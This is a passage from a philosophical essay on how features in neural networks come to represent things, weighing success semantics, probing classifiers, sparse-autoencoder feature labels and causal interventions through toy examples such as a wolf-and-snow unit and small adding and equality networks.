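If h is accurate 95% of the time and the later layers follow it 80% of the time, the network gets 77% right. Success now depends on two quantities, and we can measure one of them, h's accuracy, with the output disconnected. "The network does well because h is accurate about wolves and the later layers follow h" is a real explanation because either half could turn out to be false. In the original network, the later layers always follow h (*u* is 1), so h's accuracy and the network's success rate couldn't differ.

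Artiga argues that if the standard theory is circular, then Shea's version probably is too. Success is still one of Shea's conditions for content, so it helps determine what counts as accurate. But success only helps determine which correlation matters, not how strong that correlation is on a new set of photographs. We need that strength to explain why the network does well on one set and badly on another.

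In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Shea allows for structural correspondence as well as correlation. In a structural correspondence, relations among the parts of a representation match relations among the things it represents, as distances between dots on a map match distances between towns. On Shea's general view, internal states stand in usable relations to the world and interact with each other to perform some task. He says that such accounts apply equally well to deep neural networks.

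### Maps that lead people astray

Shea holds in the 2018 book that "correct and incorrect representation explains successful and unsuccessful behavior". Cameron Yetman thinks this ties representation too closely to success. In *Representation in large language models*, he describes navigating with a map of Toronto whose compass rose points the wrong way, while making only half of the right turns the map calls for. He would reliably get lost, but he would still have a map. The rewired network is similar, since it gets 95% of the first set wrong by relying on a unit that nearly always identifies wolves correctly.

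Yetman therefore ties representation to robust behaviour, which is behaviour that small changes in the surroundings don't disrupt. On his account, an internal state represents something if the state carries information about that thing, the system can use the information, using it enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state helps cause that behaviour. He argues that these conditions are sufficient together but leaves open whether all of them are necessary.

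His measure of information is mutual information:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X), the entropy of X, is the average uncertainty about its value, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Since h is on for half the photographs in each set, it has an entropy of one bit, like a fair coin. Knowing whether there is snow removes all of that uncertainty, while knowing whether the animal is a wolf removes about 0.71 bits in the first set and none in the even set. The network responds to snow in the same way in both sets, but its success in picking out wolves falls sharply when the backgrounds change. Yetman's conditions therefore seem to favour "snow", though one could object that changing nearly half the backgrounds is not a small change. "A pale patch at the bottom of the picture" may also meet the conditions, and because they are only sufficient, they don't rule out h representing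 both.

The map example is a better objection to success semantics than to a theory based on history, like Shea's. Shea can say that the rewired unit still means "wolf" because of what it did in training, just as a map still shows Toronto when someone holds it upside down. It's also hard to see how training could produce a network that had only ever failed. If engineers trained a network to give wrong answers, training would reinforce those answers, so they would count as successes.

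### What h is supposed to detect

A follower of Rorty can accept everything about correlations, including that they explain why the network does well, because a correlation is only a fact about how h and the photographs go together. But to say that h is sometimes *wrong*, we have to say which correlation h is supposed to maintain. Rorty objects to the word "supposed", using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a visual system that responds to symmetry. In the wild, a shape whose left half mirrors its right half is often an animal seen from the front. Rorty thinks nothing settles whether the system is supposed to detect symmetry, animals, or being watched.

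Williams illustrates Shea's reply with a frog that snaps at small, black, flying things. The habit became established because those things were usually flies, which are food. Their size and color did nothing to keep the frog's ancestors alive, so the frog fails when it catches something small and black that isn't food. By the same reasoning, the visual system is supposed to detect whatever made the response to symmetry useful.

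If we reason as Shea does about the frog, h was trained to detect wolves, because calling a husky on snow a wolf raised the loss, however much snow was in the picture. But h lowered the loss, and so was kept by training, only because it came on for snow and snow went with wolves. We can therefore also reasonably say that the earlier layers detect snow for the later ones, and that the error occurs in the later layers, which use snow as evidence of a wolf. Teleological theories can support either answer, since they can appeal to the systems that produce a representation as well as those that use it.

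*The physics of representation* (Poldrack, 2020) describes a similar dispute in neuroscience, about a brain region that responds strongly to faces. Some researchers think the region is specialised for faces, and others think it is specialised for telling apart things that a person knows well, since it also responds to cars in car experts and to birds in birdwatchers. One way to separate such explanations is to put them all into one statistical model and measure how much of the activity each explains that the others do not. For h, the test would depend on the 50 photographs in the first set where animal and background don't go together. The unit follows the snow in all 50, so "wolf" explains nothing more once the model includes snow.

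As Poldrack notes, this method can only compare the candidates that researchers thought to include, so it would not rule out the pale patch if no one had listed it. It also tests what h responds to, while Rorty asks what h is supposed to respond to. Evidence that h always follows snow is what we would expect if h were a bad wolf detector.

Perhaps h is instead supposed to detect pictures that somebody would *label* "wolf". The loss function used only the labels that people had attached to the photographs. If they had labelled every malamute a wolf, training would have rewarded the network for calling malamutes wolves. This hardly matters in an image classifier with careful labels, but in a language model the difference between what people write and what is true matters a great deal.

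### Language models and the capital of Poland

Most language models first learn to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Some then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which reviewers compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answers they prefer, and its scores guide further changes to the model.

Williams argues that pretraining and human feedback create different standards of success. Suppose that Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anybody had heard. A language model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about the capital but right about what people usually write. Pretraining rewards only the second kind of accuracy, so it does nothing to discourage the most probable continuation of a text when that continuation is false. Human feedback can discourage an answer for being false, so a model trained with it can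 acquire the task of giving true answers. Williams says that Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue for a similar conclusion.

The contrast is probably less sharp than this. Reviewers can reward only what they believe to be true, so if none of them had heard about Kraków, they would prefer "Warsaw". The model's scores are another step away from the facts, because they come from a network that predicts what reviewers would prefer. Reviewers do seem to know the facts often, and to prefer the answers they do for that reason, but many of the people who wrote the pretraining texts also knew the facts and wrote what they did because of them. So we are again choosing between links in a chain of causes, as with the snow and the wolves.

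In any case, the task of the whole model doesn't settle what each feature represents. Williams points out that a model could use facts about the world as a step towards predicting text. For example, to continue a passage in the voice of somebody bad at geography, it might start from the real capital and then pick a different city. This matters for Rorty's argument because, if a feature in such a model stood for the real capital of Poland, its accuracy would depend on geography, while the model's success would depend on predicting words. After the capital moved to Kraków, the feature would be wrong but the prediction would still be good.

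It is harder to show that any model works this way. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system trained only on text can learn patterns among words but has no way to connect the words to things. Structural correspondence offers a possible reply, since a model could reproduce the pattern of relations among things without any contact with them. Abdou and colleagues, whose 2021 study Williams describes, gave colour words to three language models and found that words for similar colours produced similar activations. The match with human colour perception was modest but statistically significant. However, the way people use colour words may itself reflect how similar the colours are, so a model that had learned only patterns of word use could produce the same match.

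For this reason, Williams says a correspondence can give a feature its content only if the model exploits it. The model's processing must be sensitive to the internal relations, and its success must depend on how well those relations match the thing represented. If slight differences in hue between neurons happened to match something outside the head, the match would give the neurons no content, because nothing in the brain reacts to their hue. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that attention heads, the parts of a language model that compare activations at different places in a text, do react to relations between activations. He thinks some older designs had no operation for this.

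Williams reports an experiment in which Merullo and colleagues (2024) found that language models turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" by adding a list of numbers to the activations at certain layers. Adding the same list when a model was about to answer "China" could make it answer "Beijing" instead. Adding it had no effect in 37% of cases, and in many others it only raised the right city's rank among the possible answers. The result suggests that the models use a relation between activations, but it leaves open whether that relation represents capitals or words that often occur together.

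To find out, Williams proposes changing the two correspondences separately. This is possible because they sometimes differ. For example, people probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja. Researchers could shift a layer's activations to fit the real capitals better, then shift them to fit the patterns of words better, and see which change helps the model more at its own task. Chen and colleagues (2023) did part of this with locations. When they pushed two models' activations for city names away from the values that matched the cities' real coordinates, the models became much worse at naming the country each city is in. But they didn't run the same test on patterns of words. They also scored the answers on factual accuracy rather than on how well the models predicted text, which on Williams's account was the models'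 only task because they had only been pretrained.

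## What probes and feature labels measure

Williams's test for telling geography apart from patterns of words requires a researcher to alter a model's activations and run the model again. Many claims about what a feature represents rest on the simpler evidence that people can read a property off the activations. This evidence appeals to anyone who wants to answer Rorty, because researchers can collect it without knowing how well the network does at its task.

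### Reading a property off the activations

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the usual probing method. A researcher runs a trained network on inputs that people have already labelled, such as sentences with each word's part of speech marked, and records the activations at one layer. The researcher then trains a probe on some of the examples to predict the label from the activations alone, and reports how often it is right on examples held back from training. The simplest probes are linear. For each possible label, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, and it picks the label with the highest sum. Other probes are small neural networks.

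Scoring a probe does not involve the network's own task. In Belinkov's example, the network classifies the sentiment of a text while the probe predicts parts of speech, so a researcher could disconnect the network's output without changing the probe's score. The people who label photographs for snow rely on other beliefs, as the carpenter did with the second tape, but not on how well this network identifies wolves.

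Belinkov notes that training a probe is also a way to estimate mutual information, the quantity in Yetman's account. The figure of about 0.71 bits for h and wolves in the first set comes from the formula for the entropy of a property with two values, whose probabilities are p and 1 − p:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Before we know whether h is on, p is 0.5 and the entropy is 1 bit. Once we know, p is either 0.95 or 0.05, and the entropy falls to about 0.29 bits.

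These figures do not determine what h means. A unit that was active exactly when there was no snow would also carry 1 bit about snow, and a probe would score 100% by learning to predict snow when the unit was off. A probe's mistakes are also different from a feature's. If a probe for "wolf" gets 50 of the first 1,000 photographs wrong, its 95% score could mean either that h misrepresented the animal 50 times or that h was right about snow every time and the probe treated snow as a sign of a wolf.

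### Why a high score comes cheap

A network computes every activation from its input, and a layer may lose very little of the information in that input. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a flexible enough probe with enough training examples can then learn any task from the activations. If the pixels show that a dog is a husky, and a layer preserves the pixels, a large probe could learn to identify the breed itself, even though the network never sorts dogs by breed. Belinkov also reports studies in which probes extracted a good deal of information from networks with random weights.

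Hewitt and Liang's remedy is to test the same probe on meaningless labels. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model that turns each word in a sentence into a list of numbers, for each word's part of speech (one of 45) and for the word it depends on grammatically. In the control task for parts of speech, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always count as an adverb. Knowing grammar doesn't help with these labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

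| Probe and task | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, parts of speech | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units, parts of speech | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units, parts of speech | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units, dependencies | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

The three probes predicted real parts of speech almost equally well, but the one with 1,000 hidden units was large enough to memorise most of the random labels too. On dependencies, that probe did slightly better on the random labels than on the real ones. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and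 Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which makes the random labels easier to memorise.

The random-label control has a weakness. To recall a word's random label, a probe has to identify the word from the activations, and the layer does contain that information. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a case where this caused a problem. A probe that works by prompting the language model got 74.48% of the random parts of speech right, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test had suggested the opposite. So a high score on random labels may be partly due to the information in the layer, not just to the probe.

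Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, estimate how many bits it would take to send the labels to someone who already had the activations. A complicated rule takes more bits to send than a simple one, so the measure penalizes complex probes. Even so, it seems impossible to entirely remove the influence of the choice of probe on the result. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DIRECTPROBE*, trained the same kind of classifier several times on a task about the meanings of prepositions, and its accuracy varied by as much as 8% between runs.

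Memorisation is a real problem, but some results clearly pass the check for it. *Refit the Probe* (2026) covers small networks trained on formal puzzles, such as tracking whether a count is odd or even. On that puzzle, probes trained on the real labels scored between 99.97% and 100%, while probes trained on shuffled labels stayed within 0.2 percentage points of chance (50%).

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, takes high selectivity to indicate that a probe succeeds because the activations "genuinely" encode the property. The unit h shows why this is too strong. A probe that reads only h receives just an on or off value, so it can't memorise individual photographs, and on shuffled labels it would score about 50%. Its selectivity would be about 50 points for "snow" and 45 for "wolf", so both labels would pass. The control rules out memorisation, but the probe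 scores well on "wolf" because most of the wolves in the first set were photographed on snow. Testing on held-back photographs from that set wouldn't reveal this, because they have the same mix of backgrounds. The score for "wolf" falls to 50% only when the probe is tested on the even set.

Researchers who suspect a particular confound can control for it. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes use activations from different points in a language model's written reasoning to predict which ones will recover the answer when patched in elsewhere. Activations from earlier points succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only how early they came. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same point and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes scored higher than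 their controls, by averages of 0.284 and 0.263 for the two models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that the probes detect something besides position, though it may not be what the researchers have in mind, as in the example of "snow" and "pale patch at the bottom".

### Information that the network does not use

A probe can also find exactly the property that the researcher had in mind and still contribute nothing to explaining the network. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, prove this with a tiny network that adds three digits, i, j and k. It has three units in the middle:

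u₁ = i + j  
u₂ = i + j + k  
u₃ = k

output = 0 × u₁ + 1 × u₂ + 0 × u₃

Given 4, 5 and 6, the units u₁, u₂ and u₃ take the values 9, 15 and 6, and the output is 15. The network gets the whole sum from u₂, because u₁ and u₃ have outgoing weights of zero, like the unit that tracked the time of day. A probe can still read the sum of the first two digits from u₁ and the third digit from u₃ without error. Someone relying on the probe could easily conclude, wrongly, that the network adds the first two digits and then adds the third to the result, as a person might.

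Accuracy and success are completely separate in this network, though Rorty complained that we can't separate them. We can check that u₁ is accurate about i + j without looking at the output, and u₁ would stay accurate if we changed the last weight to make every nonzero answer wrong. But u₁'s accuracy explains none of the network's success. So probes give a realist an independent test of accuracy, though the realist also needs to show that accuracy explains success, which probes don't do.

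Something similar seems to happen in networks that nobody set up to produce it. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and it got 88% of the test examples right. Probes could decode how the objects of the two sentences were related at nearly every location tested, but interventions found only a few locations where the network used this information. Subtracting the control score made no qualitative difference, apparently because none of the probes could memorise the control task's labels for whole phrases, so the subtraction lowered the scores by about the same amount everywhere. For words like "every" and "not", there were so few combinations to memorise that selectivity was close to zero.

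Belinkov describes another experiment, by Ravichander and colleagues, in which a property made no difference to the right answer in the training examples. Probes could sometimes predict the property anyway. Training can leave information in a network as a by-product, so even in a trained network, the presence of information doesn't show that it helped to lower the loss.

### Labels written by language models

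Someone who uses a probe has to choose the concept first, and the same is true of much work on steering language models. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers usually decide beforehand which texts exemplify a concept and which do not. For example, they tell a model to be honest in some inputs and to lie in others, then use the average difference in activations as the direction for honesty. That direction might equally represent having been told to be honest, and the method alone would not reveal this.

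A sparse autoencoder allows researchers to start from the features instead. It is a second, smaller network that learns to describe the activations of the first as a sum of a few directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the sum roughly like this, where x is the list of activations at one layer:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a direction, and each z is how strongly that direction is active on the current input. Training lowers the squared error of the sum plus a penalty equal to a constant λ times the total size of the z's. The penalty pushes most of the z's to zero. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 2,304 activations per layer, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with 73,728 directions, of which 80 to 320 were active at a time. Researchers hope that each direction will correspond to one recognisable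 thing, even where single units do not.

Researchers' choices partly determine how fine an autoencoder's features are. Williams and colleagues report that researchers have no principled way to choose between finer and coarser sets of features. Williams and colleagues doubt that this is a problem, since researchers could prefer one set for predicting a model's outputs and another for detecting deception. Their view is close to Rorty's view of vocabularies as tools.

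73,728 features are too many to label by hand. In the first large attempt to automate the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) used GPT-4 to label every unit in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. For each unit, GPT-4 received passages of text with the unit's activation on each token (a word or piece of a word) and wrote a short description of what activated the unit. A language model then used only that description to predict the unit's activation on each token. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

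OpenAI acknowledged, in a text that AI Singapore reposted in 2024, that the vast majority of the labels for units in GPT-2 scored poorly and that GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did. Average scores rose when a more capable model wrote the labels. The units themselves had not changed, so a label's score partly measures the labeller's skill.

The method has since become much cheaper. EleutherAI, a research group, estimates that labelling 1.5 million autoencoder features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 by earlier methods. Researchers also use quicker ways to score the labels. In a test called "fuzzing", a language model uses the label to predict whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activated the feature. In "detection", it predicts which passages contain any such token.

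### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

If a high score showed that training had given a feature some meaning, labels for an untrained network should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained autoencoders on the trained models and on several scrambled versions. One version replaced every weight with a random number, keeping only the average and spread of each original set of weights. Another was the model before any training. In a control, the model kept its trained weights but received new random numbers for every token, so the same word looked different each time it appeared.

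For each autoencoder, Heap and colleagues drew 100 features at random and had a version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights write the labels and take the fuzzing test. On the largest Pythia model, the results for the trained and scrambled versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and scrambled was wider for the smaller models. In an earlier study of a single-layer network, label scores did distinguish trained from random weights, so the overlap doesn't occur in every network. It may also not occur with every kind of data, since autoencoders found much more structure in trained chess-playing models than in random ones.

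People can label features even in a scrambled network, whose weights are random, because the network still starts from the same numbers each time it processes the word "Paris", and those numbers leave some trace in the later layers. An autoencoder can find a direction that is active for "Paris" and little else, and "the word Paris" describes that direction very well. Heap and colleagues found that features in the scrambled models did tend to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests that they had become more abstract, but the label scores did not reflect this difference.

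The scrambled models were very bad at predicting text, so they are an unusually clear case of label scores that do not depend on task success. They also make it hard to treat a high score as evidence of representation in the stronger sense. On a teleosemantic theory, a feature in an untrained network has no function, so it can't have content or be wrong. Someone who thinks that carrying information is enough for representation could accept that the scrambled network represents the word "Paris". But they would have to explain, without appealing to training or use, what would count as an error in what the feature represents, because the network is untrained and does nothing useful.

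Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. They first built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, so they could check which ones an autoencoder found. When some directions were active much more often than others, as researchers find in practice, all four autoencoder designs they tested explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them frequently active ones, and the best recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations fairly well without finding most of the directions that make them up.

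They then trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for their labels, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.69 compared with 0.72 on a test of how precisely single features match known concepts. Some of these autoencoders could still learn quite a lot. In one version, each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A direction within that limit could reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to its start. Even so, if a method's scores hardly change when a researcher restricts the directions it can learn, those scores are weak evidence that it has found the network's own directions.

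### A good fit with the wrong concept

Suppose a language model has to label h after seeing ten photographs from the first set that activate h. Since 95% of those photographs show wolves, there is roughly a 60% chance that all ten do. "Wolf" would then be a sensible label, and it would predict h correctly 95% of the time on new photographs from the first set. Even if the model read the examples carefully, they would lead it to a label that is wrong, or at least worse than "snow".

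*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al., 2023) addresses this problem by treating a label as a claim that a unit activates on all and only the texts that refer to the concept. Testing that claim requires texts chosen with the label in mind as well as those that activated the unit most strongly. For h, testing "wolf" would require pictures of wolves on grass, where h stays off, and testing "snow" would require pictures of snow without animals. When Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 this way, even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates.

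This test is better and would quickly eliminate "wolf", but it can hide misrepresentation. Suppose a researcher tests the label "snow" with pictures of white sand, and h activates. The test counts this against the label, so "snow or white sand" will score better, even if h represents snow and is misrepresenting the sand. OpenAI raised its scores in much this way, by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and then revising the labels to fit how the units responded. This raises Fodor's puzzle, because the revisions improve the label's score, but after enough of them h will never count as wrong about anything.

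A researcher could reject the revised label and say that h means "snow" but misrepresents the sand as snow. The label's score doesn't support this claim, because every mismatch counts as an error in the label and never as an error in the feature. The researcher would need another reason to keep "snow", most likely from what the rest of the network does when h activates.

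## How causal interventions assign content to a feature

On the causal-role view, a feature represents a concept if the concept's presence causes the feature and the feature then drives behaviour in the way that concept should. In a thermostat, for example, cold bends a metal strip, which turns on the heating, a sensible response to cold. If somebody bends the strip by hand in a warm room, the heating still comes on, and it seems natural to say that the strip wrongly indicates cold.

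This view has several advantages. It rules out features like unit u₁ in the adding network, which had no effect on the output. It also keeps a feature's content from depending on who labels it, because what activates the feature and what the feature then does are facts about the network. A feature has a causal role even on inputs the network gets wrong, so we can define content without appealing to success. And researchers can show how a feature interlocks with the rest of the mechanism, as Rorty demanded, by changing the feature and observing the effects in later layers.

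The word "should" in the definition is hard to apply to the wolf and husky network because nobody decided what snow should do there, as the thermostat's designers did for cold. Supporters of the view usually write down a simple procedure that the network might be following and work out what each part would do if it were. They then intervene on the network to see whether the parts behave that way.

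### Removing, adding and swapping

Ablation removes a feature's contribution, for instance by setting its activation to zero or to its average value. If the network then does worse, the feature mattered on those inputs, but we haven't learned what it represented. Cutting a radio's power cable silences the radio, though the cable doesn't carry the programme. If nothing changes, other parts of the network may have compensated for the feature's removal.

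Steering adds a direction to the activations:

new activations = x + αd

Here x is the original list of activations, d is the direction and α sets the strength. If a language model starts writing about snow when a researcher adds the "snow" direction, that direction can produce talk of snow. This doesn't show that the model normally produces it that way, because a large α can push the activations to values that no ordinary text would cause. Adding a concept can also be harder than removing one. In *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026), researchers got all their models to drop a concept from their text, but adding a new one was harder in models whose feature directions were further from right angles to each other.

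An interchange intervention runs a network on one input but gives a feature the value it takes on another. It is the most informative of these methods because it lets a researcher test a prediction about a specific output. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a network that adds three digits. Suppose some location carries the sum of the first two. The researcher runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, but gives that location the value it takes on 4, 5 and 6. The output should then be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the location carried only the first digit, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if it carried the whole sum, the output would be 15.

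In the adding network from the discussion of probes, swapping u₁ in this way leaves the output at 6, and swapping u₂ makes it 15. An output of 12 would have been the wrong answer to 1 + 2 + 3, but it would have confirmed the researcher's account of how the network adds. The swaps therefore refute that account, which a probe had seemed to confirm.

Such predictions can fail. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text. In one example, the correct intermediate value was 2 and the remaining step was to add 3. The researchers swapped in an activation from a problem where the intermediate value was 12, so they predicted an answer of 15. The other problem's own answer was 11, so an answer of 11 would have suggested that the model had copied the final answer instead of using the swapped value. The model's answer changed in only 13 of 384 trials, and the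 researchers concluded that the changes did not support their prediction.

### Repairing an error

Harding calls her three criteria for representation Information, Use and Misrepresentation. A probe that does well on new inputs is enough to establish Information. She describes interventions for establishing the other two. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read a property from the activations, so she uses probes as stand-ins for those layers. An intervention must have the right effect on every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in, which might mean every linear one.

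Let v be the activations on one input and v′ the activations after the intervention, and let q(v) be the probabilities that a probe gives to the possible labels. To "ablate" a property in Harding's sense, the intervention must make the probe less certain:

H(q(v′)) > H(q(v))

It must also leave everything else alone, which Harding calls the control condition. If r is a probe for any other property, its probabilities should hardly change:

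D(r(v) ‖ r(v′)) ≈ 0

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure that is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart.

Harding first proposed that a network uses a piece of information if an intervention meant to remove it makes the output worse. She later added that the output must get worse "in an expected way", after a referee gave her an example. A language model continues "the man with the children" with a probability of 99% for "is" and 1% for "are". If ablating grammatical number changes these to 50% each, the model was using number. If the model switches to 99% "was" and 1% "were", its output may be worse, but it still treats the subject as singular, so the intervention must have disturbed something else.

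A "modify" intervention also meets the control condition, but it moves the probe towards a chosen set of probabilities, t:

D(t ‖ q(v′)) < D(t ‖ q(v))

When t is the truth, Harding calls this a "correct" intervention. She applies it to BERT's mistake about "John danced waltzes across the room". If a probe gives "waltzes" a 20% chance of being a noun and an intervention raises this to 90%, the divergence from the truth falls from about 2.3 bits to about 0.15. If BERT then gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, Harding concludes that BERT's activations had misrepresented the word.

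If the intervention changed only one part of what the activations indicated, and this corrected BERT's answer, then that part caused the error. The control condition checks that nothing else relevant changed. If the intervention also changed what the activations indicated about "danced", that change might have corrected the answer. Trying the same edit on sentences that really are ungrammatical would also help, because an edit that made BERT accept everything would correct this error too.

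Ayonrinde and Jaburi require less than Harding for Misrepresentation. A researcher need only be able to patch information into the activations and predictably make the model more likely to mistake an input for one that has the property. This shows that a feature could mislead the later layers, whereas Harding's test can show that a feature misled them on a particular input when no researcher had altered the activations.

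The simplest way to correct BERT's activations would be to copy them from a sentence where the same word is clearly a noun. Harding points out that this assumes the other sentence's activations are right and the two sentences are alike in every other relevant way. Another method changes the activations in small steps, each in the direction that most improves the probe's output. Harding suggests adding a penalty for any step that changes the other probes' outputs.

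Harding's test doesn't settle what h represents. Switching h off for a husky on snow fixes the network's answer, but it corrects an error in h only if h represents "wolf", because h was already accurate if it represents "snow". The control condition can't distinguish these two possibilities on the first set of photographs, because any change to h changes what probes detect about both properties. Harding accepts that content may really be indeterminate in such cases and recommends looking for inputs that have one property without the other.

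On the even set, a probe for "wolf" does no better than chance, so "wolf" fails Information. But setting h at random leaves task success at 50%, because it makes as many answers wrong as it corrects. Harding judges use by the effect on task success, so "snow" fails Use on average, even though h's information about snow determines every answer the network gives.

### Matching a network to a simpler model

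Causal abstraction avoids this difficulty by comparing the network's output with a simpler model's prediction, whether or not that prediction is the right answer to the task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) starts with causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from the values of others. Running the model means applying these functions in order, starting from the inputs. An intervention replaces one or more of the functions, usually with a fixed value.

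A neural network, N, is a causal model with a variable for every unit. Let S be a simpler causal model. S is an abstraction of N if there is a map τ from the activations in N to the values of the variables in S, and a map ω from interventions on N to interventions on S, such that:

τ(Run(Nᵢ)) = Run(S_ω(i))

This equation must hold for every intervention i that ω covers, where Nᵢ is the network after the intervention. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result into the terms of the simple model. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then run the simple model, and we must get the same result. In the simplest version, each variable in S corresponds to its own group of units in N, and S leaves out any remaining units.

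Their example is a network that takes four numbers and answers whether the statements "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" have the same truth value. For 2, 2, 5 and 3 the answer is "no", because the first statement is true and the second is false. Psychologists use a version with pictures to test whether people and animals can recognise a relation between relations. Humans and chimpanzees can, but pigeons have not shown that they can.

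The simple model checks the first two numbers, checks the last two and then compares the results. The network has four units in its first hidden layer:

a = g(x₁ − x₂)  
b = g(x₂ − x₁)  
c = g(x₃ − x₄)  
d = g(x₄ − x₃)

The function g turns negative numbers into zero, so a and b are both zero if the first two numbers are equal. Otherwise one of them is the size of the difference. The units c and d do the same for the last two numbers. Let m = a + b and n = c + d. A second hidden layer computes g(m − n), g(n − m), m and n, and the output unit combines them with weights of 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99:

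output = g(|m − n| − 0.99(m + n))

An output of zero means "yes", and anything above zero means "no".

| Run | a, b, c, d | Output | Network's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 5, 3 | 0, 0, 2, 0 | 0.02 | "no" | "no" |
| The same, with a and b from an input beginning 1, 4 | 0, 3, 2, 0 | 0 | "yes" | "no" |
| 0, 200, 0, 1 | 0, 200, 0, 1 | 0.01 | "no" | "yes" |
| The same, with a and b from an input beginning 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | "yes" | "yes" |

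The second row shows an interchange intervention. In the simple model, the matching intervention changes the first check from "equal" to "unequal". Both checks are then "unequal", so the simple model also gives "yes". "Yes" is the wrong answer for 2, 2, 5 and 3, but the hypothesis predicts it.

One successful swap shows only that the two models agree in one case, but the definition requires them to agree in every case. Geiger and colleagues give their simple model only zeros and ones as inputs. The formula implies that the match also holds for all whole numbers from 0 to 199. It fails when both pairs are unequal and one difference is more than 199 times the other, as in the third row.

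Units in trained networks rarely match a simple model's variables this neatly. Geiger and colleagues report that earlier work with a network trained on this kind of task found no groups of units that matched the variables. The researchers found a match only after rotating the axes used to describe the layer, so that each variable corresponded to directions that combined several units.

### How a causal role gives a feature its content

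The units a and b carry more information than the simple model needs, since the size of the difference can be read from them as well as whether there is one. But for whole numbers up to 199, the size never affects the answer, so the pair functions as an equality check, and Geiger and colleagues assign its content on that basis. A variable in the simple model gets its content from its place in the procedure, and the units that match the variable inherit this content. If the last two inputs stand for facial expressions, then c and d together represent whether the two faces have the same expression.

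Geiger and colleagues assume that a network's inputs and output already have content, and set aside how they acquired it. Their account therefore explains how features inside the network get their content from the inputs and output. A follower of Rorty could accept this and still say that the content came from the people who decided what the four numbers stand for. This objection seems weaker for a classifier, because actual snow helped to cause the pixels in its input, but Geiger and colleagues don't develop that point.

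The account also has to allow for misrepresentation. Suppose damage to the equality network keeps b at zero. On the input 1, 4, 5, 3, the first pair is (0, 0), as if 1 and 4 were equal. The network therefore answers "no" when it should answer "yes". Setting the pair to (0, 3) restores the right answer. This is a "correct" intervention in Harding's sense, and it locates the error in the first pair of units.

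The failure on 0, 200, 0 and 1 has a different cause. Both pairs of units correctly indicate "unequal", and the mistake happens in a later layer. Swapping in a smaller difference repairs this answer too (last row of the table). But the first pair indicates "unequal" both before and after the swap, so the swap didn't correct what that pair represented. A successful repair is therefore evidence of misrepresentation only if the researcher knows which property the intervention changed.

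Even the damaged network can be interpreted so that nothing in it misrepresents anything. With b stuck at zero, the first pair is (0, 0) exactly when the first number is no greater than the second. If that is the pair's content, it is correct for 1 and 4, and the error is in the later layers, which treat "no greater than" as "equal". A simple model with this check would match the damaged network exactly, while the original simple model no longer does.

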